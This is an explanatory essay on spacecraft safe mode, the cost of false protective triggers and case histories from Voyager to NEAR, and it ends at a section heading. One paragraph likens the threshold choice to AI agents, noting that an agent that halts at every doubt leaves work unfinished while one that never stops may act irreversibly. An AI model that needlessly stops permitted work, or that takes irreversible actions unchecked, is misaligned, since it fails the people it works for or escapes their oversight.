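# Spacecraft safe mode as a case study in costly protective fallbacks

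## What safe mode does and the two errors it can make

Safe mode is a minimal state that a spacecraft enters when its onboard checks detect trouble. The craft turns off its instruments and other non-essential equipment, abandons its schedule, and stays powered, warm enough and able to receive commands until engineers on Earth have worked out the problem. Engineers call entering this state safing, and a 2018 study counted 240 cases of it. Safe mode is one kind of fallback, a reduced mode that a system enters to limit harm. It is part of fault protection, the hardware, software and procedures that detect faults and respond to them. NASA also calls this fault management.

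Satellites near Earth pass over their ground stations often, so their operators can do much of the monitoring. Operators can't watch a distant probe as closely, because a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and about a day to reach Voyager 1. Nobody can fly out to make repairs either. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft marked as not yet approved, lists further delays. The craft stores its data until the next scheduled contact, computers on the ground decode them, and people then have to notice the problem, discuss it, write commands, get them approved and wait for an antenna. An event can begin and end before any data about it reach Earth. To be useful, a response must take less time than what the handbook calls the "time to criticality", which runs from the fault to the moment when its effects have put a mission objective beyond saving.

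The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995), a practice note from the NASA centre behind Voyager, Galileo and Cassini, calls for automatic protection on board only where operators could not practicably respond, or where the fault needs action within two weeks. The ground handles all other faults and always does the diagnosis. A safe state must therefore typically last at least two weeks. Where the aims of fault protection conflict, the note puts the safety of the hardware first, the uplink (the radio path from Earth to the craft) second and the downlink third. Ranking the uplink above the downlink makes sense because engineers can still command a craft that receives but cannot transmit.

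### One safing from start to finish

Suppose an instrument on a probe bound for Jupiter develops a short circuit. The short draws current, and the voltage on the main power line sags. An onboard check called a monitor compares that voltage with a set limit, or threshold, many times a second. A single reading below the threshold doesn't trigger a response, because it could be a stray sensor value or the result of a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. The monitor acts only when the readings stay low for a set time or a set number of samples, a requirement known as persistence.

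The Jet Propulsion Laboratory describes an undervoltage response that begins if the voltage stays low. The power system cuts off all non-essential loads and signals the command computer, which starts its own recovery routine. Critical memories keep their contents throughout. Where possible, designers arrange such responses so that milder remedies come before drastic ones. Safing, the general-purpose response, cancels the stored sequence of activities, shuts down the instruments and turns the craft to an attitude in which it can receive signals from Earth and send engineering data. The craft does not restart the cancelled sequence by itself.

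The craft can do all of this without identifying the short circuit. NASA's handbook classes safing as a "goal change", in which the craft stops collecting scientific data and starts preserving itself, often before anyone knows the cause of the fault.

Engineers learn of the event at the next contact, which may be hours or days later. The telemetry has to show which monitors tripped and which responses ran, when each did so, and preferably the readings that triggered them. The practice note also recommends "high water marks", records of how close each monitor has come to tripping, which can expose a badly placed threshold before it causes trouble. During recovery, the team diagnoses the cause and decides whether the fault was real, isolates the bad instrument or corrects the bad limit, turns equipment back on, and writes a new plan of activities to return the craft to normal operation. In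 many cases, safing is expensive far more because of this human work than because of the automatic response, which takes a few seconds.

### Flags, votes and spares

Engineers can switch protections on and off with enable/disable flags. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory asks for two flags on each response where they apply, one controlled by the stored sequence and the other by the ground or the fault-protection software. If several monitors can start the same response, each monitor also needs its own flag, so that engineers can disable one with a broken sensor without disabling the whole response. The goal is to keep every protection enabled for the entire mission, because anyone who changes a flag might leave it in the wrong position. However, engineers may disable monitors before a critical event, an activity such as an orbit-insertion burn that must happen on time or the mission is lost or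 badly delayed, to keep an erroneous reading from interrupting it.

Voting guards against a single bad component. Three computers run the same calculation, and if one result differs, the system uses the result the other two share. This detects the fault, locates it and masks its effects at once. Sensors can vote as well. The practice note requires independent detections to agree before a response starts if a broken sensor could otherwise trigger something severe, such as loss of the downlink, an irreversible hardware swap, heavy propellant use or cancellation of a critical sequence.

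The main computer must keep resetting a timer. If it stops responding, the timer runs out and triggers a reboot or a switch to a backup computer. Some spacecraft carry a separate, simpler computer just for safe mode.

All of these defences assume that duplicates fail independently, but often they do not. Hogan (2009), in *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*, points out that a design error, including a software bug, affects every unit of the same type, so switching to the spare brings the same error back. The environment can also disable both units at once. For example, a solar flare that blinds one camera-based attitude sensor also blinds an identical spare. Hogan recommends using two different designs for the same job, such as an Earth sensor backed up by a magnetometer. The guidelines cover uncrewed satellites near Earth and exclude deep-space craft, but identical units on deep-space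 craft also share the same flaws.

### The four outcomes of detection

A monitor never observes a fault directly. It compares a measurement, which contains some error, with a limit. *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, sorts the results into the four classes used in medical testing: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

| | A real fault exists | No fault exists |
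|---|---|---|
| **The monitor trips** | True positive: the response has a chance to limit the damage | False positive, or false trigger: the mission pays for a response it did not need |
| **The monitor does not trip** | False negative, or missed hazard: the damage spreads | True negative: normal operation |

Moving the threshold closer to normal readings catches more real faults but causes more false triggers, and moving it further away does the reverse. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but with a given sensor and filter, the designer can only trade one for the other.

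A missed hazard can occur only when there is a real fault, which is rare on a well-built craft, while a false trigger can occur on any day of the mission. For this reason Johnson and colleagues count false triggers against the monitor itself, as failures that could not have happened without it. They subtract this harm from the monitor's benefit, so a monitor can have a negative net value. Out of the same concern, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory requires that entering a protective response by mistake not endanger the craft or the mission. It relaxes this rule to a goal during critical events, acknowledging that a needless response in the middle of a burn may do real harm.

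### When an alarm justifies safing

The choice comes down to expected loss. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *C* the cost of one safing, *L* the loss if a real fault goes unanswered, and *s* the probability that safing prevents that loss. Carrying on costs *pL* on average. Safing costs *C* for certain, plus *p*(1 − *s*)*L* for the cases in which the fault is real and safing fails to contain it. Safing is the cheaper course when

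*C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*sL*).

Suppose that a safing loses 3 days of work, that an ignored fault would end a mission with 1,000 days left to run, and that safing always succeeds (*s* = 1). The trigger point is then 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so the craft should safe even on alarms that are almost certainly false. At the break-even point, 332 out of 333 safings are needless, but all 333 together lose only about as many days as the one necessary safing saves. Many needless safings in quiet cruise are therefore poor evidence that somebody set the limits badly.

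The value of *s* makes little difference unless it is very low. Johnson and colleagues describe a hypothetical planetary probe for which a reboot followed by safing is 95% effective in cruise and 92% effective during science operations, when the interruption itself loses data. In the example above, those figures raise the trigger point from 0.30% to 0.32% and 0.33% respectively. During orbit insertion, the same response is 0% effective because the reboot takes longer than the craft can go without control. The insertion fails anyway, so no probability of a fault is high enough to justify the response.

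*C* changes just as sharply. In a burn that must happen now, stopping loses nearly the whole mission. If it loses 990 of the 1,000 days, the craft should stop only when the fault is more than 99% certain. With *s* at 95%, the trigger point passes 100%, so the craft should never stop. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory likewise ranks finishing a critical event above the safety of the craft. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it is designed to continue its task after a fault instead of stopping. NASA's handbook contrasts a comet flyby, which needs this protection because it collects all its data in one short encounter, with a survey that can stop, wait for its operators and make up the lost coverage later.

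An obvious objection is that nobody knows *p*. The handbook warns against relying on fault probabilities. Its example is Constellation, NASA's cancelled programme of crewed exploration, whose projects were using estimated probabilities of losing the crew or the mission to help choose which faults to monitor. The handbook argues that in-flight experience shows that the parts that fail are often ones engineers had rated as unlikely to fail or had not considered, and that people underestimate both the probabilities and the uncertainty around them. It calls for a safety net under every critical function, however unlikely its failure is estimated to be.

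During cruise, the rule tolerates large errors in the estimated probability that an alarm is real. If the trigger point is 0.3%, an alarm judged 10% likely to be real still justifies safing even if that estimate is ten times too high, because the true probability would be 1%. A burn leaves no such margin. The monitor would have to be right almost every time it tripped, and few engineers could show that theirs is. Without that evidence, it is sensible to disable the monitor before the burn or require independent sensors to agree.

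### What persistence buys

Persistence is the simplest way to reduce false triggers. For example, a monitor might read its sensor 10 times a second, with each reading having a 1% chance of being bad, independent of the last.

| Bad readings in a row needed | Average time between false triggers | Delay before acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 0.1 second |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 0.2 second |
| 3 | 28 hours | 0.3 second |
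| 5 | 32 years | 0.5 second |

Each extra reading required multiplies the expected time until a false trip by about a hundred. Requiring five in a row turns a useless monitor into one that would probably never trip falsely during a mission, but it delays the response by half a second. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the fault. Johnson and colleagues note that a thermal problem can take hours or weeks to do damage, while an electrical one may take milliseconds.

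The results in that table depend almost entirely on the assumption that bad readings are independent. Suppose instead that they come in bursts. They still make up 1% of the total, but each has a 90% chance of being followed by another. A burst then starts about every 100 seconds, and two in three last for five readings or more. The five-in-a-row monitor now trips falsely about every two and a half minutes instead of every 32 years. Real disturbances often persist in this way. A stuck sensor repeats its error indefinitely, and an engine can shake a craft for longer than the filter's delay, as at the start of a burn by NASA's NEAR probe in 1998. In such cases, counting more readings from the same instrument adds little protection unless the count is long enough to outlast the disturbance. A second source that the disturbance does not affect also helps.

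### Setting the limits

NASA's handbook describes detection as three steps: a threshold, then a filter such as a "three-strike" counter, then a notice to the rest of the system. To choose the threshold and the persistence, it suggests asking what is the worst that could happen if either were two or three times as large, or a half or a tenth as large. If a change in one direction could lose the spacecraft and a change in the other would lose only a few hours, the designer can set the values to risk losing the hours.

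The handbook lists false positives and undetected faults under separate headings and has each project write its own requirements for both. It gives no general rule for weighing one error against the other. It notes that most missions have at least one false trigger, so designing the spacecraft to cope with one can matter as much as avoiding it. It also warns that the most severe fault may not be the worst case to test. A monitor easily finds a severe propellant leak, but a smaller leak can stay below the threshold until too much propellant is gone.

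A threshold that suits one phase of a mission may not suit the next. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a monitor that checks for leaks by looking for lopsided thruster firings. Its threshold can be tight during cruise but needs to be looser during science operations, when the craft manoeuvres a great deal. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory therefore wants engineers to be able to change thresholds by command, without new flight software. It also allows a response to relax the thresholds as it runs, because a craft that has just reconfigured itself will produce odd readings for a while.

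Engineers weigh the two errors most explicitly for crewed rockets, where a false trigger loses the mission and a missed hazard can kill the crew. In *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, Melcher, Cruz and colleagues describe how to put upper limits on the probabilities of both errors for the Space Launch System, NASA's crewed Moon rocket. An abort trigger is the chain of sensors, electronics and software that detects a condition from which the crew must escape. The engineers first map this chain, then work out how each kind of failure would distort the reading. They put an upper limit on the probability of each failure and combine the limits in a fault tree, a diagram of which failures together produce the error. Finally, they repeat the calculation with software that discards suspect sensor data, to see whether the software is worth including. If a failure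 might push the reading either way, they count it in full against both errors. This deliberately overstates the risk, so if the result still meets the requirement, they don't need a finer analysis.

Their worked example, which uses partly fictitious data, has four pressure sensors whose average goes to three flight computers. Normal pressure is 40 pounds per square inch, and the trigger calls for an abort if the average stays below 25 for the persistence period. If one sensor fails to zero, the average drops to 30, which is not low enough for an abort. A second such failure lowers it to 20 and causes a false abort. But if the true pressure has fallen to 20 and a single sensor sticks at its maximum of 60, the average is 30 and the trigger misses the emergency. A designer who only counted sensors would not notice that the system can tolerate one fault without a false abort, yet can miss a real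 emergency because of one fault.

Over a ten-minute ascent, the probability of a false abort is at most about 1 in 1.8 million, and the probability of missing an emergency, if one occurs, is at most about 1 in 2.7 million. Software that discards suspect data removes the sensor failures just described, but it lowers each figure by only about 10%, and its own possible failures offset part of the gain. The reduction is small because all the leading contributors are common-cause failures, in which one defect or loose connection disables several redundant parts together. Shared faults in the flight computers' hardware account for about three quarters of the false-abort figure, and sensor checks cannot reduce those. Melcher and colleagues use such results to decide whether to fly a trigger at all, since it should be left off the rocket if it aborts healthy flights too often or misses too many failing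 ones.

Builders of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as code or e-mail, face a similar choice. An agent that stops at every doubtful step leaves its work unfinished, but one that never stops may do something irreversible. The person who could settle the doubt is often away from the screen, so the builders have to decide in advance how much doubt should stop the agent.

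## Voyager to Galileo, 1977–2002: protective timers and retuning in flight

Controllers on Earth ran NASA's first two probes to Jupiter, Pioneer 10 and Pioneer 11, entirely by command. Both craft were simple and stayed stable by spinning. Their successors, Voyager 1 and Voyager 2, had to hold cameras steady and keep a narrow antenna beam on Earth from so far away that a command would take hours to arrive. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore wrote protective routines into the Voyagers' computers. *Voyager Telecommunication*, NASA's technical account of the radio systems, lists five routines, which respond to a weak transmitter, a long silence from Earth, trouble with attitude control, errors in the command computer and a drop in voltage. Three of the five switch to spare hardware.

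### Voyager 2's launch in 1977

Voyager 2 launched from Florida on 20 August 1977 with its gyroscopes and computer already running, ready to take control when the spacecraft separated from the rocket. Murray (1989), who was JPL's director at the time of the launch, describes the ascent in *Voyager and the Grandest Tour Ever*. The gyroscope readings failed the software's checks, and the software switched to backup sensors. The switch changed nothing because the backups were on the same shaking rocket. It did no harm either, because the rocket's upper stage was steering and the software did not yet control the thrusters.

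More trouble began a minute and a half after Voyager 2's own solid-fuel motor finished its 45-second burn. A ten-foot arm carrying the camera unlatched and shook the craft harder than engineers had expected. The software switched thrusters, then parts of the computer, and finally ran the procedure for lost orientation. That procedure shut down most communication with Earth while the craft searched for the Sun, and 79 minutes passed before Voyager 2 radioed that it was stable.

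JPL had designed the procedure for a hardware failure billions of miles away, where engineers on Earth could do little to help. Just after launch they could have helped, but the procedure had cut off the measurements they needed. Two of them, Ted Kopf and Chris Jones, worked out from scattered transmissions that the computer hardware was fine and that some of the software's parameters were slightly wrong. Dust shaken loose by vibration caused further disturbances, because sunlight made the particles brighter than the guide stars and the star tracker turned the craft to follow them. JPL corrected Voyager 1's software, added a mechanism to soften the release of its arm, and launched it 16 days after its twin.

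NASA's *Voyager Gyro Swap During Launch Phase (1977)* (1996), an entry in the agency's lessons-learned file, blames engineers for leaving the protection enabled during launch, when the spacecraft did not need it. This is compatible with Murray's explanation but suggests a different remedy. Better parameters would have made false triggers less likely, while disabling the gyroscope check until separation would have prevented them during the ascent, at little risk, since the rocket was still steering. Disabling the check would not have helped with the arm, which came loose after separation.

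### How the command-loss timer works

The command-loss timer guards against a craft losing its ability to receive commands, which nobody on the ground can repair by radio. The timer restarts whenever a valid command arrives, and Voyager's controllers usually send one every week for this purpose. If the timer runs out, the software switches to redundant receiving hardware, one unit after another, until a command gets through. In the version NASA describes for the mission's later years, the software makes four such attempts and then turns to a stored backup program. That program starts two weeks after the first attempt and collects and transmits data until the craft stops working.

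The timer measures only the time since the last command, so its reading is the same whether the receiver has failed or nobody has sent anything for a week. A procedural error or a station fault on Earth can therefore trigger the response. Shortening the timer restores contact sooner after a real failure but makes the response more likely to trigger during a lapse on the ground.

### April 1978

On 6 April 1978, Voyager 2's software switched from the prime receiver to the backup. *Voyager 2* (1997), an unofficial chronology, reports that controllers had sent the craft nothing for over a week. It says the project had grown complacent after launch, with staff leaving to work on Galileo and a manager dividing his attention between the two missions.

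The prime receiver had been working, but the backup had a failed capacitor that nobody had noticed. Controllers ordered the craft back to the prime receiver, which failed soon afterwards. They could no longer command Voyager 2 and had to wait seven days for the timer to run out again. The software then returned the craft to the damaged backup.

The capacitor had allowed the receiver to follow changes in frequency. The craft and the ground antenna move relative to each other, mainly because the Earth rotates, which shifts the frequency of every signal (the Doppler effect). A healthy Voyager receiver can follow a signal across about 100 kilohertz, but the damaged one can follow it across only about 100 hertz, a thousandth of that range. Engineers at the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas, programmed the transmitter to vary its frequency so that the signal would reach the craft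 almost unshifted. According to Butrica's *Voyager*, a NASA history, a station near Madrid sent the first test on 13 April and received the craft's acknowledgement 53 minutes later.

Controllers have to keep up this workaround for the rest of the mission. A temperature change of a quarter of a degree shifts the receiver's frequency by about 100 hertz, enough to make it miss a command. Controllers search for the right frequency about twice a week, and they send no commands for up to three days after any onboard change that affects the temperature. In October 1978 they also loaded the spacecraft's memory with commands for a minimal set of observations at Jupiter and Saturn, in case they lost contact permanently.

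The timer first triggered falsely, when the prime receiver was healthy and people on the ground had made a mistake. Within about a week it triggered again, this time correctly, because the prime receiver had failed. Without the timer, nobody could have commanded Voyager 2 again.

How much damage the lapse did depends on why the prime receiver failed. NASA's *Receiver 1 Power Converter Failure on Voyager 2 (1978)* (1996) attributes the failure to over-length screws, which pushed conductive caps against poorly insulated areas. A flaw like that might have broken the receiver anyway, leaving Voyager 2 on the same damaged backup, only later. But if switching the receiver off and on caused the failure, the missed command led to the loss of the mission's one good receiver. The order of events makes this second possibility plausible but doesn't prove it.

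### Magellan's lost signals, 1990–1991

Magellan, which mapped Venus by radar, had a much shorter timer. It reached Venus on 10 August 1990, and JPL lost its signal for about 11 hours on 16 August and for 17 hours on 21 August. According to JPL's *Magellan's Venus Mapper Lost* (1990), the craft responded by turning towards the Sun for power, finding a guide star, and using it to aim a medium-gain antenna at Earth. If no command arrived within 18 hours, the software treated the guide star as the wrong one and began a search for Earth. Engineers revised the safing system after August. When contact failed again on 15 November, a basic signal returned within 40 minutes, as JPL's *Magellan Experiences First Signal Lost* reports. But the underlying error remained. JPL's *Venus Mapping Lost* (1991) records ten hours of lost data in March 1991 and ten and a half lost orbits later that year. Engineers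 found the cause only in the summer of 1991, almost a year after the first loss. A defective program that JPL used to write software for several spacecraft had introduced a software error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spacecraft ‘Bug’ Said to Be Fixed by NASA* (1991), which put the total loss at 1% of the mapping data.

### Galileo's two-stage safing

Galileo, launched towards Jupiter in October 1989, had one section that spun and another that stayed still so that it could aim its cameras. The spin bearing assembly joined the two sections and contained electrical brushes, which are contacts that carry current between moving parts. Two redundant sets of command electronics, called strings A and B, ran the craft.

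Ralph Basilio and David Durham of JPL describe a two-stage safing routine. The first stage cancelled the active command sequence, switched off most non-essential loads and put a message in the telemetry to alert the flight team. It then called the second stage, which stopped all attitude-control tasks except a turn towards the Sun every 12 hours and put the radio into a known state. The routine also moved the instrument platform to protect its sensors from sunlight and thruster exhaust.

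Galileo first entered safe mode in January 1990, after the team went ahead with a planned calibration of the star scanner despite a fault the evening before. The fault had switched attitude control from gyroscopes to stars, and the team hoped the calibration data would help explain it. In the new mode, with no star reference available, the software could not control the joint properly. Monitors tripped, the attitude computer reset and the craft entered safe mode. Engineers reproduced the behaviour on a test bed and had a preliminary explanation within hours, but recovery took 23 days. The team gave up the rest of the cancelled sequence and cut two days from the next one, which contained the Venus flyby.

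### The resets of 1991

On 26 March 1991, one of Galileo's two strings detected a power reset in the electronics of the non-spinning section. It signaled the other string and shut itself down, and the other string put the spacecraft into safe mode. The same thing happened on 3 May and 20 July. Each reset signal was momentary and left no permanent fault.

Engineers traced the signals to the joint. *Spacecraft Safing Summary* (2000), from NASA's Planetary Data System archive, explains that debris from the brushes probably formed weak electrical paths between the contacts. Each path then blew open before its resistance fell enough to carry much current. The leakage was harmless, but it could trip a reset signal in the command computer, and the fault protection responded as designed.

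The first of these recoveries lasted 31 days. The team spent 13 of those days restarting the string that had shut down, which nobody had done in flight before. JPL's *Galileo Unexpectedly in Safing Mode* (1991) announced that the team would have to postpone unfurling the main antenna, which later failed to open for unrelated reasons.

In May the reset affected the string that was sending engineering data to Earth, and the telemetry stopped. The safing routine did not reroute the data through the other string, a weakness engineers already knew about. The team at first suspected a problem at the ground station, whereas in Voyager 2's case a lapse on the ground had looked like a fault on the spacecraft.

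Restarting the string took seven days this time, because the engineers recognised the fault and left shorter pauses between steps. By the end of the series, they could complete a recovery in less than a week. The turn towards the Sun during safing could also leave the craft without suitable guide stars, and the team then had to send commands one by one until it found some. The engineers changed the response so that the craft would hold its attitude if it had a star reference and its software indicated that it was pointing at Earth. They then discovered that the software never checked whether the stored "earth vector" really pointed to Earth, so they could keep the craft in any attitude they wanted by storing a different direction.

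For the flyby of Gaspra in October 1991, the first of any asteroid, the team prepared a recovery that might take as little as 40 hours. Basilio gives three conditions for a recovery this fast: the team must know the likely cause and how the craft will respond, have the corrective commands ready, and know exactly what state the craft must be in to resume. Galileo had launched with only a general plan, which couldn't meet these conditions because it had to cover causes nobody had identified yet. NASA's *Galileo Spacecraft Safing Recovery Anomalies* (1995) is more critical, attributing two difficult recoveries to the lack of a formal plan and to out-of-date records of the craft's state. Galileo passed Gaspra without a reset.

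### Software that handled the reset

Six more resets put Galileo into safing between June and September 1993, one of them 17 days before its flyby of the asteroid Ida. Galileo had less time to spare after it reached Jupiter in December 1995. In August 1996 a software timing problem, unrelated to the joint, caused a safing that ended the return of data from the first flyby of the moon Ganymede. The resets resumed in 1998. Of the 22 unplanned safings that the Planetary Data System lists up to November 1999, 12 followed bus resets, so called because the signal affected the data bus that links the craft's electronics.

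JPL responded with a "bus reset patch", new software for the onboard computer that checked for the known symptoms of the glitch and corrected the effects without calling the safing routine. JPL's *Galileo Proves Old Spacecraft Can Learn New Tricks* (1999) describes the patch's first real test, on 3 May 1999, when two resets occurred as Galileo approached the moon Callisto. The patch handled both, the stored sequence kept running, and two days later Galileo made its observations from as close as 1,322 kilometres.

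### The Io flybys

JPL had left Io until late in the mission because it orbits deep in Jupiter's radiation belts. On 10 October 1999, about 19 hours before closest approach to Io, a reset in string B put Galileo into safe mode. The patch had been working for five months, but it evidently did not cover every kind of reset.

The flight team diagnosed the trouble, restored the spacecraft and sent a new sequence, which took effect only hours before the flyby. The recovery took less than half the time of the Gaspra plan's best case. Galileo made its close-range observations of Io but lost those scheduled between the safing and the restart.

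On 17 January 2002, Galileo entered safe mode about half an hour before its closest approach to Io. Its radio signal took about 35 minutes to reach Earth, so Galileo had passed the closest point before anyone could know that its instruments were off. The mission lost the measurements planned for closest approach, including close-up images of the side of Io that always faces Jupiter, which no spacecraft had seen well since Voyager. Galileo never flew close to Io again. The flyby still bent its path as planned, towards the plunge into Jupiter that ended the mission in 2003.

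### The evidence for carrying on after a reset

When JPL first relied on the patch, 11 safings had followed bus resets and none of the resets had damaged the spacecraft. This was limited evidence that Galileo could safely carry on after a reset, because it had safed every time. The sample was also small. Suppose a safing near a moon would lose one flyby, while ignoring a dangerous reset would lose all six that remain. Carrying on then has the lower expected loss only if fewer than one reset in six is dangerous. But even if one in six were dangerous, 11 harmless resets in a row would occur about 13% of the time.

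The diagnoses were better evidence than the count. In 1991, the team found after each reset that the signal had been momentary and the hardware was working. Safing cannot repair broken hardware, so the hardware had probably never failed. The debris theory explained why the shorts cleared by themselves, and the two resets on the way to Callisto showed that Galileo could safely continue after at least some resets.

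The stakes had also changed since the cruise, when safing meant weeks of work for the team but little lost science, while losing the craft would have meant losing everything planned for Jupiter. By 1999 Galileo had completed its main two-year mission, and a single flyby made up a much larger share of its remaining work. The case for the patch would have been considerably weaker in 1991, even with the same evidence about the resets.

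The main risk was that a real fault might produce the same symptoms. If a short in the joint had lasted, the patch might have cleared the first signal and left the instruments running while the fault grew worse. An error in the patch could also have disrupted the command computer that the craft depended on. JPL limited these risks by writing the patch for one recognisable fault and leaving the safing routine in place for others, such as the code error that caused a safing in November 1999.

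Engineers were also less sure of the cause than the debris theory suggests. SpaceRef's *Four Weeks on Galileo February 25* (2002), a mission status report, attributes the resets since 1998 to accumulated radiation damage. It also describes a reset nearly 13 million kilometres from Jupiter, far outside the worst of the radiation, that surprised the team and may have had a different cause. The symptoms the patch checked for could therefore have come from more than one fault, and the harmless resets of the early 1990s were only partial evidence about the later ones.

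## SOHO, NEAR and Mars Polar Lander, 1998–1999: bad limits and untested fallbacks

Galileo's team lost time and observations when the spacecraft entered safe mode, but safe mode always protected the spacecraft. Three other missions fared worse in 1998 and 1999 because nobody on the ground had caught mistakes in their protections. The solar observatory SOHO lost contact with Earth for weeks. The asteroid probe NEAR reached its target 13 months late. Mars Polar Lander probably switched off its engines 40 metres above the surface.

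### SOHO's stopped gyroscope

The European Space Agency (ESA) supplied SOHO, and NASA operated it through a contractor. The craft watches the Sun from about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth and had just completed its two-year main mission. Its safe mode, Emergency Sun Reacquisition, ran on hard-wired analogue circuits without the attitude computer. It used thrusters, Sun sensors and one gyroscope that measured roll, the craft's rotation about the axis pointing at the Sun. To recover, controllers first had to return control to the computer in an intermediate mode that also used thrusters.

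SOHO had three roll gyroscopes. Gyro A served the safe mode, Gyro B fed a monitor that tripped if the craft rolled too fast, and Gyro C served the computer. Gyroscopes wear out, and after another European satellite had trouble with its gyroscopes, SOHO's operators began stopping theirs whenever they could. They could safely stop Gyro A only because a software function would spin it up again if the craft entered safe mode.

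The standard command sequence for stopping the gyroscopes switched that function on. In February 1997 the operators added an option for stopping Gyro A to a different sequence, and the person who wrote it left out the command that enabled the function. The Joint NASA/ESA Investigation Board (1998) found that nobody outside the operations team knew about the change. An engineer from SOHO's manufacturer had told the team by e-mail that they must re-enable the function every time they stopped Gyro A.

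The option went unused for 16 months. Then a scheduling problem with the ground antennas led the team to combine a gyroscope calibration and a thruster manoeuvre in one continuous sequence on 24 June 1998. They did not need to stop any gyroscope between the two, but the script stopped Gyro A.

### Three safings in five and a half hours

Another faulty command sequence left Gyro B on a high-gain setting, so it showed 20 times the true roll rate. At 7:16 p.m. Eastern time, this falsely tripped the gyro's monitor and SOHO entered safe mode. The team found and corrected the setting but did not notice that Gyro A was not spinning.

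Three hours later they handed control to the computer, which was now using Gyro A. A running gyroscope shows a slight rotation even when the craft is motionless, so the computer subtracts a known drift from each reading. Gyro A was not spinning, so it read zero, and subtracting the drift produced a tiny false rotation. At the drift rate the team had loaded, this added up to an apparent roll error of about 0.15 degrees in 15 minutes. The computer fired thrusters to correct it. SOHO began to roll, but Gyro A still read zero, so the thrusters kept firing. In less than a minute the roll was fast enough to trip Gyro B's monitor, this time correctly.

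The team now had conflicting readings from two gyroscopes. Gyro A showed no rotation, while Gyro B showed a changing one. The thrusters were firing and the Sun-sensor readings were varying, which did not fit with Gyro A's steady zero and could have shown the team which gyroscope was wrong. The team quickly decided that Gyro B had failed and switched it off, which also disabled the roll monitor. Gyro B had caused the false trigger earlier that evening, which may have made it easier to suspect. Standard procedure required a formal review before anyone declared a key component failed, but nobody convened one.

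The computer then took control again and spun SOHO up as before, with no roll monitor to stop it. At 12:38 a.m., when the craft's pointing had drifted more than five degrees from the Sun, a different monitor put SOHO into safe mode for the third time. But safe mode also depended on Gyro A, and without a true roll measurement it could not keep the craft stable. SOHO's telemetry stopped five minutes later.

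The board found that the spacecraft had no faults before the loss. It concluded that the team could have saved the craft by checking, at any point in those five hours, whether Gyro A was spinning. SOHO's designers had built the safe mode to last at least 48 hours so that operators would have time for such checks. The team began recovery about two hours after the first safing and 46 minutes after the second. The board thought the team had become overconfident because a similar shortcut in March had caused an extra safing but no lasting harm.

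The team's own script required them to confirm that Gyro A was spinning and to examine three frames of telemetry that SOHO stores from just before each safing. The old control centre could not display those frames conveniently, a defect reported in 1994. The team had started the evening in a new control centre that could, but they moved back to the old one after the first safing.

### Finding and thawing SOHO

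Engineers thought SOHO was spinning slowly with its solar panels getting little or no sunlight. ESA's *Efforts to recover SOHO spacecraft continue as inquiry board co-chairs named* (1998) reported some hope of recovery, because the panels might catch more light each day as the craft moved around the Sun. In late July, the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico located SOHO by radar. The craft responded to a signal on 3 August and sent telemetry five days later. Its hydrazine fuel had frozen, and controllers thawed it gradually. On 16 September, almost 12 weeks after losing contact, they fired the thrusters to stop the spin and turn SOHO back to the Sun.

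By December all the instruments were working, but ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998) noted that the craft no longer had a spare roll gyroscope, which made recovery from any future safing riskier.

### NEAR's aborted burn

NASA's NEAR, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built and operated, had been flying for nearly three years when it approached the asteroid Eros. On 20 December 1998 it began the first and largest of four burns that were to put it into orbit on 10 January. The main engine was supposed to fire for 15 minutes but shut down within a fraction of a second.

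A monitor had tripped because sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10 metres per second squared, which could mean that the engine was pushing the craft off course. The software averaged four readings, covering 0.04 seconds, before comparing them with the limit, but this did not smooth out the shaking at ignition, which probably exceeded 0.15 metres per second squared. The NEAR Anomaly Review Board's *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999) describes the shaking as a reasonable response to a normally abrupt start. The propulsion module hung from the base of the craft and flexed when the engine lit, and the accelerometers picked up the motion.

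The team had fired this engine once before, in July 1997, and the data showed a similar jolt. Nobody realised what the jolt meant for the limit, or that it might matter more as the craft used up propellant and became lighter. The board thought the software should have ignored the accelerometers during ignition, or at least used a higher limit or more filtering then.

This false trigger might have done very little harm. NEAR already carried commands for a second attempt the next day, and the team had planned further backup dates. The board thought that with a correct abort script, NEAR could probably have used one of these opportunities and entered orbit in January as planned. Aborting on a doubtful reading was therefore sensible by the *C*/(*sL*) rule, but only if the fallback worked.

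### Tumbling for eight hours

NEAR's thrusters controlled its attitude during a burn. At other times it used reaction wheels, which turn a craft by changing speed and need no propellant. The abort script should have returned control to the wheels, but that command was missing, so NEAR used thrusters to start the 19-degree turn that would face its solar panels to the Sun. When the script cut power to the thrusters, the craft was turning at about one degree per second, too fast for the wheels to stop it before it swung past the Sun.

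| Time after the abort | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 seconds | The script cuts power to the thrusters, leaving the wheels in control |
| 37 seconds | Earth loses the signal |
| 5 minutes | The panels are still not facing the Sun, and NEAR drops to a lower safe mode |
| 38 minutes | The thrusters begin the first "momentum dump", a series of firings to remove excess rotation |
| 43 minutes | A second dump begins and runs past its five-minute limit |
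| 59 minutes | The voltage drops and the power system turns off the data recorders, erasing them |
| 8½ hours | The last dump begins |
| 27 hours | Earth regains the signal |

The missing command also explains the second dump. The thrusters kept their power for a few seconds after the first dump ended. The control system was still set to steer with thrusters, so it fired them to turn back towards the Sun, which added rotation again. After the second dump overran, a protective rule switched to a backup control unit. The backup started with default settings, including control by the wheels, which should have ended the problem.

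Instead, the dumps continued. The protective rule switched between control units five times, then reached its limit on switches and stopped intervening. Over the next seven hours, NEAR made eight more dumps, the longest lasting more than 1,000 seconds. In all, it made 15 dumps and used 29 kilograms of fuel, about a sixth of what it had been carrying.

The board judged that the onboard protection had done everything its designers intended, but no more. It had kept the battery from running flat but had not prevented the kind of fuel loss it was there to prevent. The board called this failure "a clear design flaw".

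### What the NEAR board could not explain

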